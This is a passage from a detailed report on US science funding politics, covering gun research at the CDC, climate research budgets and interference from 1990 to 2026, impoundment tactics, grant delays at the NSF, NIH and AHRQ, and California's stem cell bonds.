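The number of researchers has also grown. Crifasi recalled about 60 at a conference on guns and young people in 2018, and 700 at a firearm research conference in 2023. The comparison is rough because these were different events, but in 2016 Alcorn had found only about a dozen people publishing actively in any given year. The new money is concentrated in a few places that already had researchers. The University of Michigan received 23% of it, and seven states received 64%. Kelly Drane, research director at Giffords' law centre, attributes this concentration to the shortage of researchers after years of little funding.

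### The money in 2025 and 2026

The funding has been under threat for most of its existence. In November 2023 the House voted, largely along party lines, to end it, but the effort stalled. The Biden administration asked Congress to add $22.5 million to the CDC's share in 2024 and did not get it.

In April 2025, mass layoffs at the Trump administration's health department removed many employees of the CDC's injury centre, including people who worked on violence prevention. That year the administration also froze gun research money and later released it. For FY2026 the House proposed no money for gun research, while the Senate proposed keeping the full $25 million.

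The Senate's position prevailed, at least for the CDC. The CDC's *FY 2026 Operating Plan* lists $12.5 million for "Firearm Injury and Mortality Prevention Research", the same as in FY2025. The plan does not cover the NIH's half. It also shows only what the CDC intends to spend, not whether the money has reached any laboratory, and the agency now has fewer people to review applications and sign awards.

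The CDC's $12.5 million for gun research has not changed since FY2020, while prices have risen by roughly a quarter, so it buys about a fifth less research than it did then. It makes up 1.6% of the injury centre's $761 million budget, compared with 6% in FY1996.

Congress has not settled the figure for FY2027. If negotiations continue into January, the new House majority will take them over, with DeLauro in line to lead the committee that writes the bill. Debra Houry, then the CDC's chief medical officer, told CNN in 2024 that some of the research would "stop immediately" if Congress stopped funding it.

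## How did climate research fare under each administration from 1990 to 2024?

Ten federal departments and agencies reported spending about $4.2 billion on climate research in FY2023. That money is not in a single budget line that a committee could easily find and delete, as the CDC's $12.5 million for gun research is. Presidents have requested very different amounts for climate research, and since 2017 their requests have closely tracked the president's party, but the amounts Congress enacted varied much less. Interference with reports, advisers and staff has to be considered separately, because officials sometimes interfered while funding was growing.

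### One subject, many agencies

NASA flies satellites that measure things like ice and sea level, and pays scientists to analyse the data. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Department of Commerce, runs the National Weather Service and keeps long records of the air and oceans. The NSF funds university research, and the Department of Energy develops climate models on its supercomputers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025), NASA accounted for 42% of the money that agencies reported for FY2023, the NSF for 20%, Commerce for 14% and Energy for 9%.

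President George H. W. Bush signed the Global Change Research Act in 1990. It requires the president to run a coordinated research programme on global change, with a ten-year plan, and to send Congress an assessment of global change and its effects at least every four years. The Act provides no money, so Congress funds each agency separately, and the programme has no power over the agencies' budgets. In FY2020 the programme's coordinating office cost $8.1 million, and in 2022 it had three employees on loan from the agencies and 25 contractors.

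Totals for climate research depend on which projects each agency chooses to report, and they exclude the cost of observing networks such as satellite systems. Research is also only part of climate spending. Of the $11.6 billion for climate programmes in Obama's FY2014 request, 68% was for energy technology and 23% for science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Climate Change Funding from FY2008 to FY2014*.

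### George H. W. Bush and Clinton

Reported spending on the programme rose from $1.0 billion in FY1990 to $2.3 billion in FY2000, in 2023 dollars. NASA, which was building a new fleet of Earth-observing satellites, accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Bush resisted binding limits on emissions, and paying for research let him respond to the problem without them. After Republicans won control of Congress under Clinton, the House tried in 1995 to cut NASA's Earth programme, but the Senate resisted. The first national assessment came out in 2000, though the Act implied a deadline of 1994.

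### George W. Bush: a reorganisation and edited reports

George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty limiting emissions, and called for more research instead. In 2002 his administration combined the existing programme with a new initiative to form the Climate Change Science Program. This changed who set the plan more than who controlled the money. According to USGCRP's *Budget Tables* from the period, agencies remained accountable for their own budgets, which Congress funded through nine of its 13 appropriations bills.

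The Congressional Research Service describes science funding after FY2001 as "roughly constant", moving up or down by as much as 15% after inflation. Within that range, annual funding in 2012 dollars rose from $2.2 billion in FY2001 to $2.6 billion in FY2003, then fell by 26% to $1.9 billion in FY2006. Part of the rise may be bookkeeping, because the White House budget office revised its figures for FY2003 to FY2005. The fall may not have been entirely a political choice, because NASA launched the last large satellite of its new fleet in 2004, and a satellite usually costs less to operate than to build.

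In June 2005 the *New York Times* published drafts of government climate reports from 2002 and 2003 with handwritten changes by Philip Cooney, chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, who had worked for the oil industry's main trade association. He had deleted a passage on shrinking glaciers and snowpack, and changed "difficult" to "extremely difficult" in a sentence about tracing ecological changes to the climate. Cooney resigned within days. He later told a House committee that he had relied on a 2001 report by the National Academy of Sciences, which also stressed uncertainty. His critics replied that he was a lawyer changing text that scientists had already approved, and that most of his changes made the science sound less certain.

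Cooney made his edits while the programme's funding was rising to its peak, so a budget table would not have shown them. In 2006 James Hansen, NASA's best-known climate scientist, said that press officers were restricting his interviews. The agency's inspector general concluded in 2008 that the press office had marginalised or mischaracterised climate research.

The administration also missed the deadline for the second national assessment, which was due in 2004. In 2007 a federal court ruled that the delay broke the law and ordered the government to comply. The assessment came out in 2009, under Obama.

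### Obama

The stimulus law of February 2009 provided $26.1 billion for climate programmes, of which only $641 million was for research. Regular research funding also grew. NASA's Earth Science Division received $1,439 million in FY2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NASA Appropriations and Authorizations* (2015), and $1,921 million in FY2016. That was an increase of a third, or about a fifth after inflation.

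More than half of that increase came in FY2011, and Congress passed that year's spending law in April 2011, when Republicans already controlled the House. The law funded more Earth observation but barred NOAA from setting up a Climate Service, an office that would have gathered its climate forecasts and data in one place.

Automatic budget cuts reduced Earth Science funding by about $100 million in FY2013, but it then recovered. For FY2016, a Republican Congress gave Obama 99% of his request. Some House members tried to prohibit spending on the global change programme in 2013–14 and again in 2023–24, but no such rider became law, so the programme as a whole never faced a restriction like the Dickey Amendment.

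### Trump: four requests and four refusals

The table shows what presidents requested for NASA Earth Science, the largest line in the field, and what Congress enacted. Most of the amounts come from five editions of the same fact sheet (March 2019, February 2020, January 2021, March 2022 and July 2024). The FY2016 figures come from the American Institute of Physics' *FY 2016 Appropriations*, the FY2018 request from the American Geosciences Institute and the rounded FY2023 request from NASA. The last column adjusts the enacted amounts for inflation using the price index for the whole economy and is accurate to about 1%. The table omits FY2017 because Obama made that request and Congress finished the law under Trump.

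| Fiscal year | President making the request | Request ($ million) | Enacted ($ million) | Enacted compared with request | Enacted in FY2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Obama | 1,947 | 1,921 | −1% | $2.45 billion |
| 2018 | Trump | 1,754 | 1,921 | +10% | $2.35 billion |
| 2019 | Trump | 1,784 | 1,931 | +8% | $2.32 billion |
| 2020 | Trump | 1,780 | 1,972 | +11% | $2.34 billion |
| 2021 | Trump | 1,768 | 2,000 | +13% | $2.29 billion |
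| 2022 | Biden | 2,250 | 2,065 | −8% | $2.21 billion |
| 2023 | Biden | About 2,400 | 2,195 | About −9% | $2.25 billion |
| 2024 | Biden | 2,473 | 2,195 | −11% | $2.20 billion |

Each of Trump's requests for NASA Earth science was 7% to 10% below what Congress had enacted for the previous year, and each time Congress enacted a slight increase instead. Congress could refuse the cuts fairly easily because it had raised the limits on non-defence spending by $131 billion over FY2018 and FY2019, according to AIP. But as NASA's budget grew from FY2017 to FY2020, Congress increased Earth science funding by only 3%, less than inflation, and funding for exploring other planets by 48%.

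The administration also wanted to stop particular missions. For FY2019, NASA proposed ending three projects and switching off the Earth-viewing instruments on a fourth, citing "higher priorities". The three included PACE, a satellite to study ocean life and airborne particles, which Congress kept funding and NASA launched in 2024, and an instrument for mapping carbon dioxide that is now on the International Space Station. NASA did cancel a different climate instrument in January 2018, blaming its cost and technical problems.

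Trump proposed much deeper cuts at NOAA, especially in its research office. In the table below, the NASA row repeats the amounts above, and the other FY2019 figures come from AIP, American Geosciences Institute (2019) and Behrens (2019), in *Final FY19 Appropriations*.

| FY2019 | Enacted the year before ($ million) | Request ($ million) | Enacted ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Earth Science | 1,921 | 1,784 | 1,931 |
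| NOAA research office | About 550 | 322 | 566 |
| Climate Research, within that office | 158 | 99 | 159 |

NOAA's research funding rose that year. Its total budget fell by 8% because the agency was finishing its purchase of satellites and aircraft, so the drop was not a partial victory for the White House.

Some of the administration's actions did not need Congress. In August 2017 it did not renew a 15-member committee that advised on making the national assessment more useful to cities and businesses. That October the Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its grants from serving on its advisory committees, arguing that they had a conflict of interest. Federal courts rejected the rule in 2020. In November 2020 the White House removed Michael Kuperberg, the scientist who ran the global change programme.

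The fourth national assessment nevertheless came out in two volumes, in 2017 and 2018, with its findings intact. It was the only assessment to come close to the four-year deadline. The administration published the second volume the day after Thanksgiving, when few Americans follow the news. Trump said of its economic warnings, "I don't believe it."

### The Carbon Monitoring System

NASA's Carbon Monitoring System, which Congress created in 2010, nearly ended in 2018 although Congress had never voted to end it. The programme spends about $10 million a year on research grants, and the grantees turn existing measurements of carbon dioxide and methane into figures that governments can use. Eos' *New Budget Bill Rescues NASA's Carbon Monitoring System* reports that Maryland adopted a model of the state's forests from the programme to help carry out its emissions law. Boston and Massachusetts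 changed their rules on repairing leaking gas pipes partly because of research the programme had funded.

The spending law of March 2018 increased NASA's budget but did not mention its greenhouse gas programme (American Geosciences Institute, 2018), and the administration began to wind the programme down. In May the journal *Science* reported that the White House had "quietly killed" it, a phrase repeated in SBS's *White House cancels NASA program on greenhouse gas*. Within about a week the House Appropriations Committee voted unanimously to set aside $10 million for it. According to Gizmodo, John Culberson, the Texas Republican who chaired the subcommittee for NASA, credited Matt Cartwright, a Pennsylvania Democrat, with pushing to save it. In February 2019 Trump signed the law that restored the programme, and NASA invited new proposals a week later.

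NASA had not cancelled any existing grants, and Eos put the delay for new projects at a year. Some scientists probably waited longer. A George Washington University group that applied early in 2017 learned that NASA would not review its proposal, which suggests that the programme was in trouble before Congress left it out of the 2018 law.

The administration could stop the programme, which made up about half of one per cent of the Earth Science budget, because Congress had funded it as part of a lump sum without naming it. Congress could therefore increase the Earth Science budget, as it did in 2018, and still lose a programme it wanted. It solved the problem the following year by naming the programme, but it cannot name every grant competition, and its members had to learn that this one had stopped before they could act.

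### Biden

Biden requested much larger increases than Congress approved. For FY2022 he asked for 12% more for NASA Earth Science, and a Congress controlled by his own party approved 3%. For FY2024 he asked for 13% more and got no increase. By then he and the Republican House had agreed to limit annual spending in return for raising the federal debt limit.

The NSF's FY2024 budget was more than 8% below the FY2023 total, according to the Ecological Society of America's *Federal Budget Tracker*, but the FY2023 total included $1.04 billion in one-time supplementary money. Excluding that money, the budget rose about 2.5%, which is roughly level after inflation.

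Reported spending on the global change programme increased much faster, from $2.7 billion in FY2020 to $4.2 billion in FY2023, in 2023 dollars. More than half of the increase came in FY2021, under a law that Trump signed in December 2020. The NSF reported $267 million for FY2020 and $709 million for FY2021, although its whole budget grew by only about 2.5%. The Interior Department's figure rose from $41 million to $222 million. These two agencies account for nearly two-thirds of that year's increase. They probably began counting many existing projects as global change research after Biden made climate a priority, so the research itself may have changed very little.

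Biden's administration published the fifth National Climate Assessment in 2023. Biden also ordered a new assessment of the condition of nature in the United States, which the Act did not require. No separate law backed his order, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Does climate money follow the party in the White House?

After inflation, the amount Congress enacted for NASA Earth Science fell by about 6% between FY2016 and FY2021, and by another 4% over Biden's first three budgets. Its buying power was lower in FY2024 than in any year for which Trump had proposed a cut. The common claim that climate money rises under Democrats and falls under Republicans therefore doesn't fit this funding, though it does fit what presidents have requested since 2017.

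The longer record partly supports the claim. The programme's funding fell between FY2003 and FY2006, when Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, and grew in Obama's first term. But it more than doubled in the 1990s, with the growth starting under a Republican president, and rose in George W. Bush's first two years. Wider climate spending, including energy technology, nearly doubled after inflation between FY2001 and FY2008, though the budget office also changed what it counted. All of those budgets except the first were Bush's.

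Party control of Congress does not explain the pattern much better. Republicans gave Obama nearly his full request in FY2016, and Democrats refused most of the increase Biden wanted in FY2022. The overall limit on spending seems to have mattered more. Congress refused Trump's cuts when it had raised that limit, and refused Biden's FY2024 increase after agreeing to a tighter one. The stage of satellite construction also matters, as in NOAA's FY2019 budget. Party could still matter, because a Republican Congress that shared Trump's priorities could have enacted his requests.

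### Why the field had defenders in both parties

The same satellite can help forecast a hurricane this week and extend a decades-old temperature record. Farmers, airlines, shipping companies, the armed forces and local emergency services all use the data, and many of them have never taken a side on climate policy. A gap in a long record is permanent, so members of Congress can also defend continuing the record without agreeing about what causes warming. When Trump proposed cutting NOAA's budget by 23% for FY2019, members of Congress objected at several hearings, and some cited the previous year's destructive hurricanes (Henry and Wolfe, 2018, *NOAA Budget Cuts Get Chilly Reception in Congress*).

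Local jobs strengthened this support. Richard Shelby, the Alabama Republican who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, had a federal water forecasting centre in his state, and Behrens notes that his committee's report contained extensive instructions favouring the centre.

Much of the field's money therefore goes to programmes that have other purposes. GAO examined the climate funding that agencies reported for FY2017, which includes more than research, and found that only about 6% went to programmes mainly about climate. Members of Congress who wanted to cut the rest would also have to cut other work.

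The House spending bill for FY2019 is a good test of the argument because one committee decided on all these programmes at once. It cut NASA Earth Science and the Weather Service by 1% each and fully funded the main weather satellites, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2018). It cut NOAA's Climate Research by 38%, as the president had asked, which AIP reported would have ended the $48 million programme of competitive grants to outside researchers. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriations Committee Approves FY2019 Bill Funding NASA and NOAA* (2018) reports that the space programmes caused no controversy in the committee, while the parties fought over climate research. The Senate refused the cut and prevailed in the final law, so Climate Research survived because of one chamber, while the weather programmes had the support of both.

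The president drew a similar distinction in his budget requests. For FY2021 he proposed to cut the Weather Service by 4.3% and NOAA's satellite office by 0.7%, according to AGU's *President's Budget Request Is a Disappointment for Science*, but the research office by about 40%. Small grant programmes with "climate" in their names and few users outside universities had the least protection, even though they pay many of the people who turn the measurements into findings.

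Both parties supported weather forecasting, but politics still interfered with it. In September 2019 Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and the Weather Service's Birmingham office told the public that it did not. NOAA then issued an unsigned statement backing the president over its own forecasters. In 2020 an outside inquiry found that NOAA's acting head had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy.

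## Did Congress's refusal of the 2025 and 2026 cuts protect climate research?

Congress protected the climate agencies' budgets but could not ensure that researchers received the money. It refused nearly all the cuts President Trump proposed for FY2026, much as it had in his first term, when the agencies mostly spent what Congress gave them. Since January 2025, however, the administration has often spent the money late, moved it to other subjects or let it expire, and it has dismissed many of the people who run the programmes.

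### What Congress enacted for FY2026

In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to close NOAA's research office, which it saw as mainly devoted to climate, and to make very large cuts at NASA and the NSF. The House passed a spending package on 8 January 2026, the Senate passed it on 15 January, and Trump signed it later that month.

| Budget | President's request | Enacted for FY2026 | Change from the earlier level |
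|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA, climate and ocean programmes of the research office | Nothing | Near the FY2024 amount | Small |
| NOAA, total | About a quarter less | $6.17 billion | Roughly none |
| NASA science | 47% less | $7.25 billion | −1.1% |
| NSF | 55% less | $8.75 billion | −3.4% |

*Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (Zhang, 2026) confirmed the percentages after Trump signed the law. Eos (2026) gives the NASA and NOAA amounts and reports that the law funds 55 NASA missions the president wanted to end. The figure for the NSF request comes from *Congress set to reject Trump's major budget cuts* (Mervis, 2026). NASA Earth science funding fell 1.9% below FY2024 before adjusting for two years of inflation, slightly worse than NASA science as a whole (Zhang, 2026, *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts*).

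Congress did accept one of the president's proposals for NOAA, moving most weather research from the agency's research office to the National Weather Service. That leaves the office with mostly climate and ocean work, which may make it easier to cut in a later year, although the Senate's draft bill for FY2027 would again keep it open.

### The same NSF budget, with less for the geosciences

Congress gave the NSF's research account $7,176.5 million in FY2026, exactly the FY2024 amount. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compared how the NSF divided the account among its directorates in the two years. The geosciences directorate, where university scientists who study the atmosphere and oceans usually apply, lost 22%, not counting polar research. The six traditional directorates together lost $860 million. A newer directorate that supports technology and industrial partnerships gained $283 million, and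 most of the rest of that money went to agency-wide programmes, running costs and polar research. Some of the polar money will pay for climate work, so the loss to climate research may be smaller than 22%.

Congress had tried to prevent this by saying that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its FY2024 level. By Widder's figures, all six traditional directorates have fallen further than that. Zhang reported the limit as a prohibition, but Widder describes it as a direction in the spending agreement. If it appears only in report language, it does not bind the NSF. The Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, writes in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that the Senate's draft report for FY2027 also criticizes the administration for ignoring the limit.

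The NSF was also slow to award the money it had. APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026) reported that the agency had made 613 grants by mid-April 2026, about 20% of the usual number for that date in FY2021 to FY2024. Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026) reported that it was still more than $1 billion behind on 21 September, nine days before the fiscal year ended. The *New York Times* then reported that the agency had withheld $1.4 billion, about a fifth of its main research budget, as summarised in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

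Agency staff had told the office of Zoe Lofgren, a senior Democrat on science policy, that the delay came from the spending law passing late. That explains at most part of the delay. A shutdown in October and November 2025 did cause delay, but Congress did not finish the FY2022 and FY2024 laws until March, and the NSF made far more awards by April of those years. An NSF spokesman later said instead that the agency had moved the money to its own priorities that fitted the administration's wider plans, according to UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion in research funds*. The *Times* had reported that these priorities included AI and quantum computing.

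The NSF can still award the $1.4 billion until 30 September 2027, because its research appropriations normally stay available for two years. But it doesn't have to award the money to the fields Congress had in mind, and the public figures don't show how much of the $1.4 billion overlaps with the $860 million that the traditional directorates lost.

### Grants, staff and the national assessment

In 2025 the NIH and the NSF terminated or froze more than 3,800 grants, with about $3 billion unspent, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*. Most had nothing to do with climate. But lawyers for University of California researchers say the NSF searched applications for disfavoured words, including "climate change", CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports. A scientist could therefore lose a grant for mentioning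 climate in a project on something else. The injunction that the Supreme Court left in place in November 2026 protects the University of California researchers, but not scientists in other states.

The Department of Energy cancelled hundreds of clean-energy grants, saying they no longer served agency priorities. In July 2026 the Justice Department acknowledged in court that hundreds of terminations rested "solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill*. A month earlier, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had testified that politics played no part. The grants paid for technology rather than climate science, but the Justice Department's statement is the clearest official admission that politics decided who lost money. Congress put language in its FY2026 report to limit the department's use of the priorities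 clause.

The agencies also lost people. The National Weather Service lost several hundred employees in early 2025, and Congress has since provided money for hiring. In April 2025, NASA closed the New York office of the Goddard Institute for Space Studies, the climate laboratory where James Hansen had worked. The FY2026 report directs NASA to let the staff continue with minimal disruption and to consider another site nearby, which helps only those who remain.

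The budget protected the national climate assessment even less. In April 2025 the administration dismissed the nearly 400 scientists and other experts writing the sixth edition, and NASA ended the contract that supplied most of the coordinating office's staff. The authors were volunteers, so an appropriation could not have kept them in place. The Global Change Research Act still requires an assessment every four years, and since the fifth came out in November 2023, the next is due in late 2027. A court enforced the deadline against George W. Bush's administration, but only after the administration had missed it. The Act also does not specify who should write the assessment, so the administration could comply with a report by authors it chose.

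### The plan to break up NCAR

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado, builds climate and weather models that scientists around the world use. The NSF pays for it, and a consortium of universities runs it. In December 2025 Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office (OMB), announced that the NSF would break up the centre. He called NCAR one of the country's largest sources of "climate alarmism" and said that vital work such as weather research would move elsewhere.

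Colorado's two Democratic senators responded by blocking a deal on five spending bills. In the House, Joe Neguse, a Colorado Democrat, proposed an amendment requiring the NSF to keep funding and operating the centre, but the Rules Committee voted it down. In the final agreement, Congress asks the NSF only to report on how it will manage its major research centres. Congress had rescued NASA's Carbon Monitoring System in 2019 by writing the programme into law, but in January 2026 it declined to do the same for NCAR. It was more willing to protect a smaller programme, an ocean research network the administration wanted to shrink, which it had rescued by June, according to Mulkey (2026), in *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not*.

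Congress had not stopped the administration from dismantling NCAR, but a federal judge did in early June 2026. The order is temporary, as Paterson and Turner (2026) stress in *Why a federal judge handed NCAR's supporters a (temporary) victory in court*. Waldman (2026) warned in *A judge said the Trump administration can't dismantle a weather research center* that the damage might already have happened. That is plausible, because a climate modeller who has spent six months expecting to lose her job may accept another one before a judge rules. In August an environmental group filed a second federal lawsuit, as Heltzell (2026) reported in *Environmental group sues over plan to shutter NCAR*. The group called the closure "politically motivated", according to Kusnetz (2026) in *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*.

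### How a president can let money expire

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 after President Nixon refused to spend money on programmes he disliked. A president who wants to cancel an appropriation has to ask Congress, and may hold the money for only 45 days of session while it decides. The Senate can approve the request without the 60 votes most bills need, and Congress cancelled about $9 billion this way in 2025. If Congress does not agree and the president still withholds the money, the head of the Government Accountability Office can sue.

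The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains a gap in this procedure. Normally, if Congress does nothing, the agency spends the money. But if a president sends his message so late that the appropriation expires before the 45 days are over, the money goes unspent unless Congress acts. Budget lawyers call this a "pocket rescission". For money that expires on 30 September, any message sent after mid-August would have this effect.

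Trump used the method in August 2025 to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid. On 25 September 2026 he used it again for about $810 million of mostly domestic spending. The 45 days could not end before 9 November, and the House had already left Washington until after the elections. According to NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026), most of the money was for services to refugees and other migrants, but the list also included tens of millions of dollars for research and nonprofit programmes on climate change or on racial and gender minorities. The direct loss to climate research was therefore small, but the method matters more because it could work on any appropriation in its last weeks.

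The White House says the Act gives the president this "long-neglected" power, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback*. It has also argued more broadly that an appropriation sets a maximum for spending, not a minimum. The GAO replied within days that holding money past its expiry date is illegal "regardless of size", according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, also called the cancellation illegal. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered the spending wasteful but objected to the president cancelling it alone.

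The GAO has the better reading, because if a president could cancel money by choosing when to propose the cut, he would have no reason to seek Congress's agreement. However, the GAO's opinion does not release any money. In 2025 the Supreme Court let the foreign aid cancellation stand at an early stage of the case. According to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*, the Court found that the plaintiffs probably could not sue to force the spending, and it did not decide whether the method was legal. The justices also gave weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs. That authority wouldn't help him defend a cut to an American laboratory, but the question of who may sue would remain.

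The administration can also hold money back without sending Congress any message. Before an agency can spend an appropriation, OMB has to release it, usually in instalments. OMB has attached binding footnotes to some releases, and it withheld much of the FY2025 budget of the Institute of Education Sciences, which funds education research, until mid-2026. Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (2026) reports that a judge held in September 2026 that OMB had no authority to impose its political priorities through such footnotes. OMB also released NASA's FY2026 funds with new restrictions, according to APS News (2026), so if other courts agree with the ruling, agencies could challenge conditions on climate money too.

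The institute also shows that a lawsuit can speed up spending while the money is still available. Advocates sued in late June, and a judge told the institute to speed up. Education Week's *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline* (2026) reports that it spent close to $250 million between July and September, up from $87 million in the previous three months, and that only $3.5 million of its $768 million was unspent two days before the deadline. OMB was still withholding nearly half a billion dollars of the institute's FY2026 money, which expires a year later.

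### A health agency that kept its budget and stopped its grants

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funds research on making medical care safer, for example by preventing hospital infections. Congress gave the agency $345 million for FY2026. By July, AHRQ had spent less than $15 million on grants and had not issued a new one for over a year, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* (2026). On 15 July, it told researchers it was halting at least 104 grants.

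The $15 million is about 4% of the appropriation, but that figure exaggerates the shortfall because the appropriation also pays for staff, surveys and contracts, and eleven weeks of the fiscal year were left. A fairer comparison is with what the agency owed its grantees. AcademyHealth, a research group that supports the agency, counts about $100 million of halted commitments for the year. If grantees received $15 million and lost $100 million, they got about an eighth of what they could have expected.

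The agency's staff fell from about 300 to 74, and a former official told KFF Health News that all its grant managers had left. The agency could not easily restart its grants even if its director wanted to. A health department spokeswoman said the law requires the director to decide whether continuing a grant is in the government's interest. She added that the agency had not terminated the grants but had "not awarded continued funding", a distinction that may make it harder for researchers to sue. The director, Roger Klein, has argued that earlier administrations let moral views about diversity displace neutral science. But KFF Health News examined about 20 of the halted grants and found that nearly all matched priorities Klein had listed.

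AHRQ is the clearest case because almost nothing else changed. Congress cut its budget by only about 6% from FY2025, and its subject is not controversial. A climate programme would be at least as vulnerable to an administration that wanted to stop it. A general medical society sued over the agency's unspent FY2025 money in August 2025, and the case was still pending a year later.

### Delays behind a steady NIH budget

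The administration proposed cutting the NIH's budget by 41% for FY2026, but Congress kept it nearly level, at about $47.5 billion. In *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (TPR, 2026), NPR analyzed what happened to the money afterwards.

| Measure | FY2021–2024 | FY2025 | FY2026, to early July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in committing money, against the 2021–2024 average | — | 44 days | 42 days |
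| Annual renewals that arrived 90 or more days late | 0.7% | 3.9% | 2.7% |

Renewals that late are still rare, but they do disproportionate harm. Universities often lend a laboratory money to cover a gap, but typically for no more than 90 days, after which the laboratory may have to lay people off. On average, renewals went from arriving three or four days early to arriving about eight days late. The change was similar in Republican and Democratic congressional districts, which suggests a general slowdown more than the punishment of particular states.

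A former official at the NIH's genome institute told NPR that the delays occurred because her office had gone from 11 grant specialists to three, and because the health department, OMB or the White House had stopped awards she had already signed. Funding also shifted between subjects. Research on the health of racial and ethnic minorities received 29% less in 2025 than in 2024, while AI and machine learning received $468 million more.

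The administration says it is directing money to rigorous science. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, told the House Appropriations Committee in April 2026 that the agency would spend its entire budget, as it had the year before. The NIH has also begun paying for more grants in full upfront, which the health department says will give young researchers more stability, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

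That last change can reduce the number of new grants even if the agency spends every dollar. In an invented example, an agency has $10 million a year and makes five-year grants worth $500,000 a year. It normally spends $8 million on 16 older grants and has $2 million left to start four new ones. If it has to pay for all five years of a new grant at once, each costs $2.5 million, and it can't afford any in the first year. It can start more as the old grants end, and by the fifth year it is back to four. Over the five years it would start about 12 grants instead of 20. The researchers who won those 12 would be more secure, as the administration says, but eight others would get no grant.

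### The FY2027 budget

For FY2027, the president again asked Congress to cut the NSF by more than half. The House committee proposed $7 billion for the agency and the Senate committee's draft about $8.83 billion, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation. The Senate draft would also give NASA $24.9 billion and NOAA $6.2 billion (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). It directs NOAA to keep programmes the president has tried to end, including a network of regional climate centres and a programme that helps regions plan for climate risks (Gerard, 2026, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*).

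Congress had not finished the FY2027 bills by early December, and OMB was preparing for a stopgap lasting until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). That would leave the decision to the incoming Democratic majorities. Akin expects their leaders to demand limits on pocket rescissions, which Republican leaders rejected in 2026. A bill sponsored by Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, would require OMB to release money at least 90 days before it expires. This would close most of the gap in the 1974 Act, but it would need 60 votes in the Senate, and a Republican president could veto it.

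### What an enacted budget line now guarantees

When Congress funds a programme, the programme continues to exist in law, and the enacted amount becomes the starting level for the next stopgap. If Congress had agreed in January 2026 to the request to close NOAA's research office, the stopgap that began in October would have given the office no money. An appropriation also lets an agency spend the money until a fixed date, and grantees or advocates can enforce it in court if a judge lets them sue and rules before that date.

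Refusing a cut does not determine when the money will arrive, which field will get it, or whether the agency will have enough staff to award it. Congress can control more of this by writing a specific prohibition into the law. Each year it forbids the NIH to change how the agency pays universities for indirect costs, such as buildings and administration. The NIH tried to cap these payments at 15% in February 2025, but a court blocked the cap and an appeals court upheld the decision in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration*. The limit on cuts to NSF directorates has had no such effect so far.

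University climate grants and the national assessment are more exposed than satellites, because a few hundred missing grants are hard to see in an unchanged funding total. Any effect on published research will take a few years to appear.

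## How far did states and private donors replace federal money?

States and private donors replaced much of the missing money in embryonic stem cell research, some in gun research and very little in climate science. Even the stem cell money came late, and most of it went to a few states and to universities that already had wealthy donors. New Jersey paid the first state grants in December 2005, more than four years after President Bush announced his rule, and by then American research had already begun to recover.

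### The $3 billion that California voted to borrow

Californians can approve laws and state borrowing by ballot measure. In November 2004, 59% of voters approved Proposition 71, which made stem cell research a right under the state constitution, authorised $3 billion in bonds, and created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) to spend the money over about ten years. Robert Klein, a property developer, led the campaign and gave $3 million of its $25 million, according to *California's biggest stem cell experiment* (Lytal, 2020). The article comes from the University of Southern California, which has received $146.5 million from CIRM. More than 70 patients' groups supported the measure, as did Arnold Schwarzenegger, the state's Republican governor.

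Selling bonds means borrowing from investors, in this case for up to 30 years. *CIRM's Initial Processes and Funding Model* (2013), part of a review by the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the country on health, cites an estimate that the state would repay $5.5 to $6.0 billion in all. Each dollar of research would therefore cost taxpayers almost two dollars, though inflation reduces the real cost of the later repayments.

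In return, nobody could cut the programme in a bad budget year. New York's stem cell programme, which depends on the annual state budget, once went about a year without making new awards because the state was short of money. With bonds, though, future taxpayers have to pay for the research even if it produces no treatments. The Institute of Medicine thought bonds were reasonable as a modest supplement to ordinary research funding, but pointed out that using them more generally would only replace arguments over this year's taxes with arguments over future taxes.

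CIRM gave out roughly $300 million a year once it was running. Furman and colleagues report that the NIH spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cell research nationwide in FY2008, but CIRM's total also included money for buildings, training and work on other kinds of stem cells. The NIH spent $938 million on stem cell research of all kinds that year, so California's programme was about a third as large as the NIH's.

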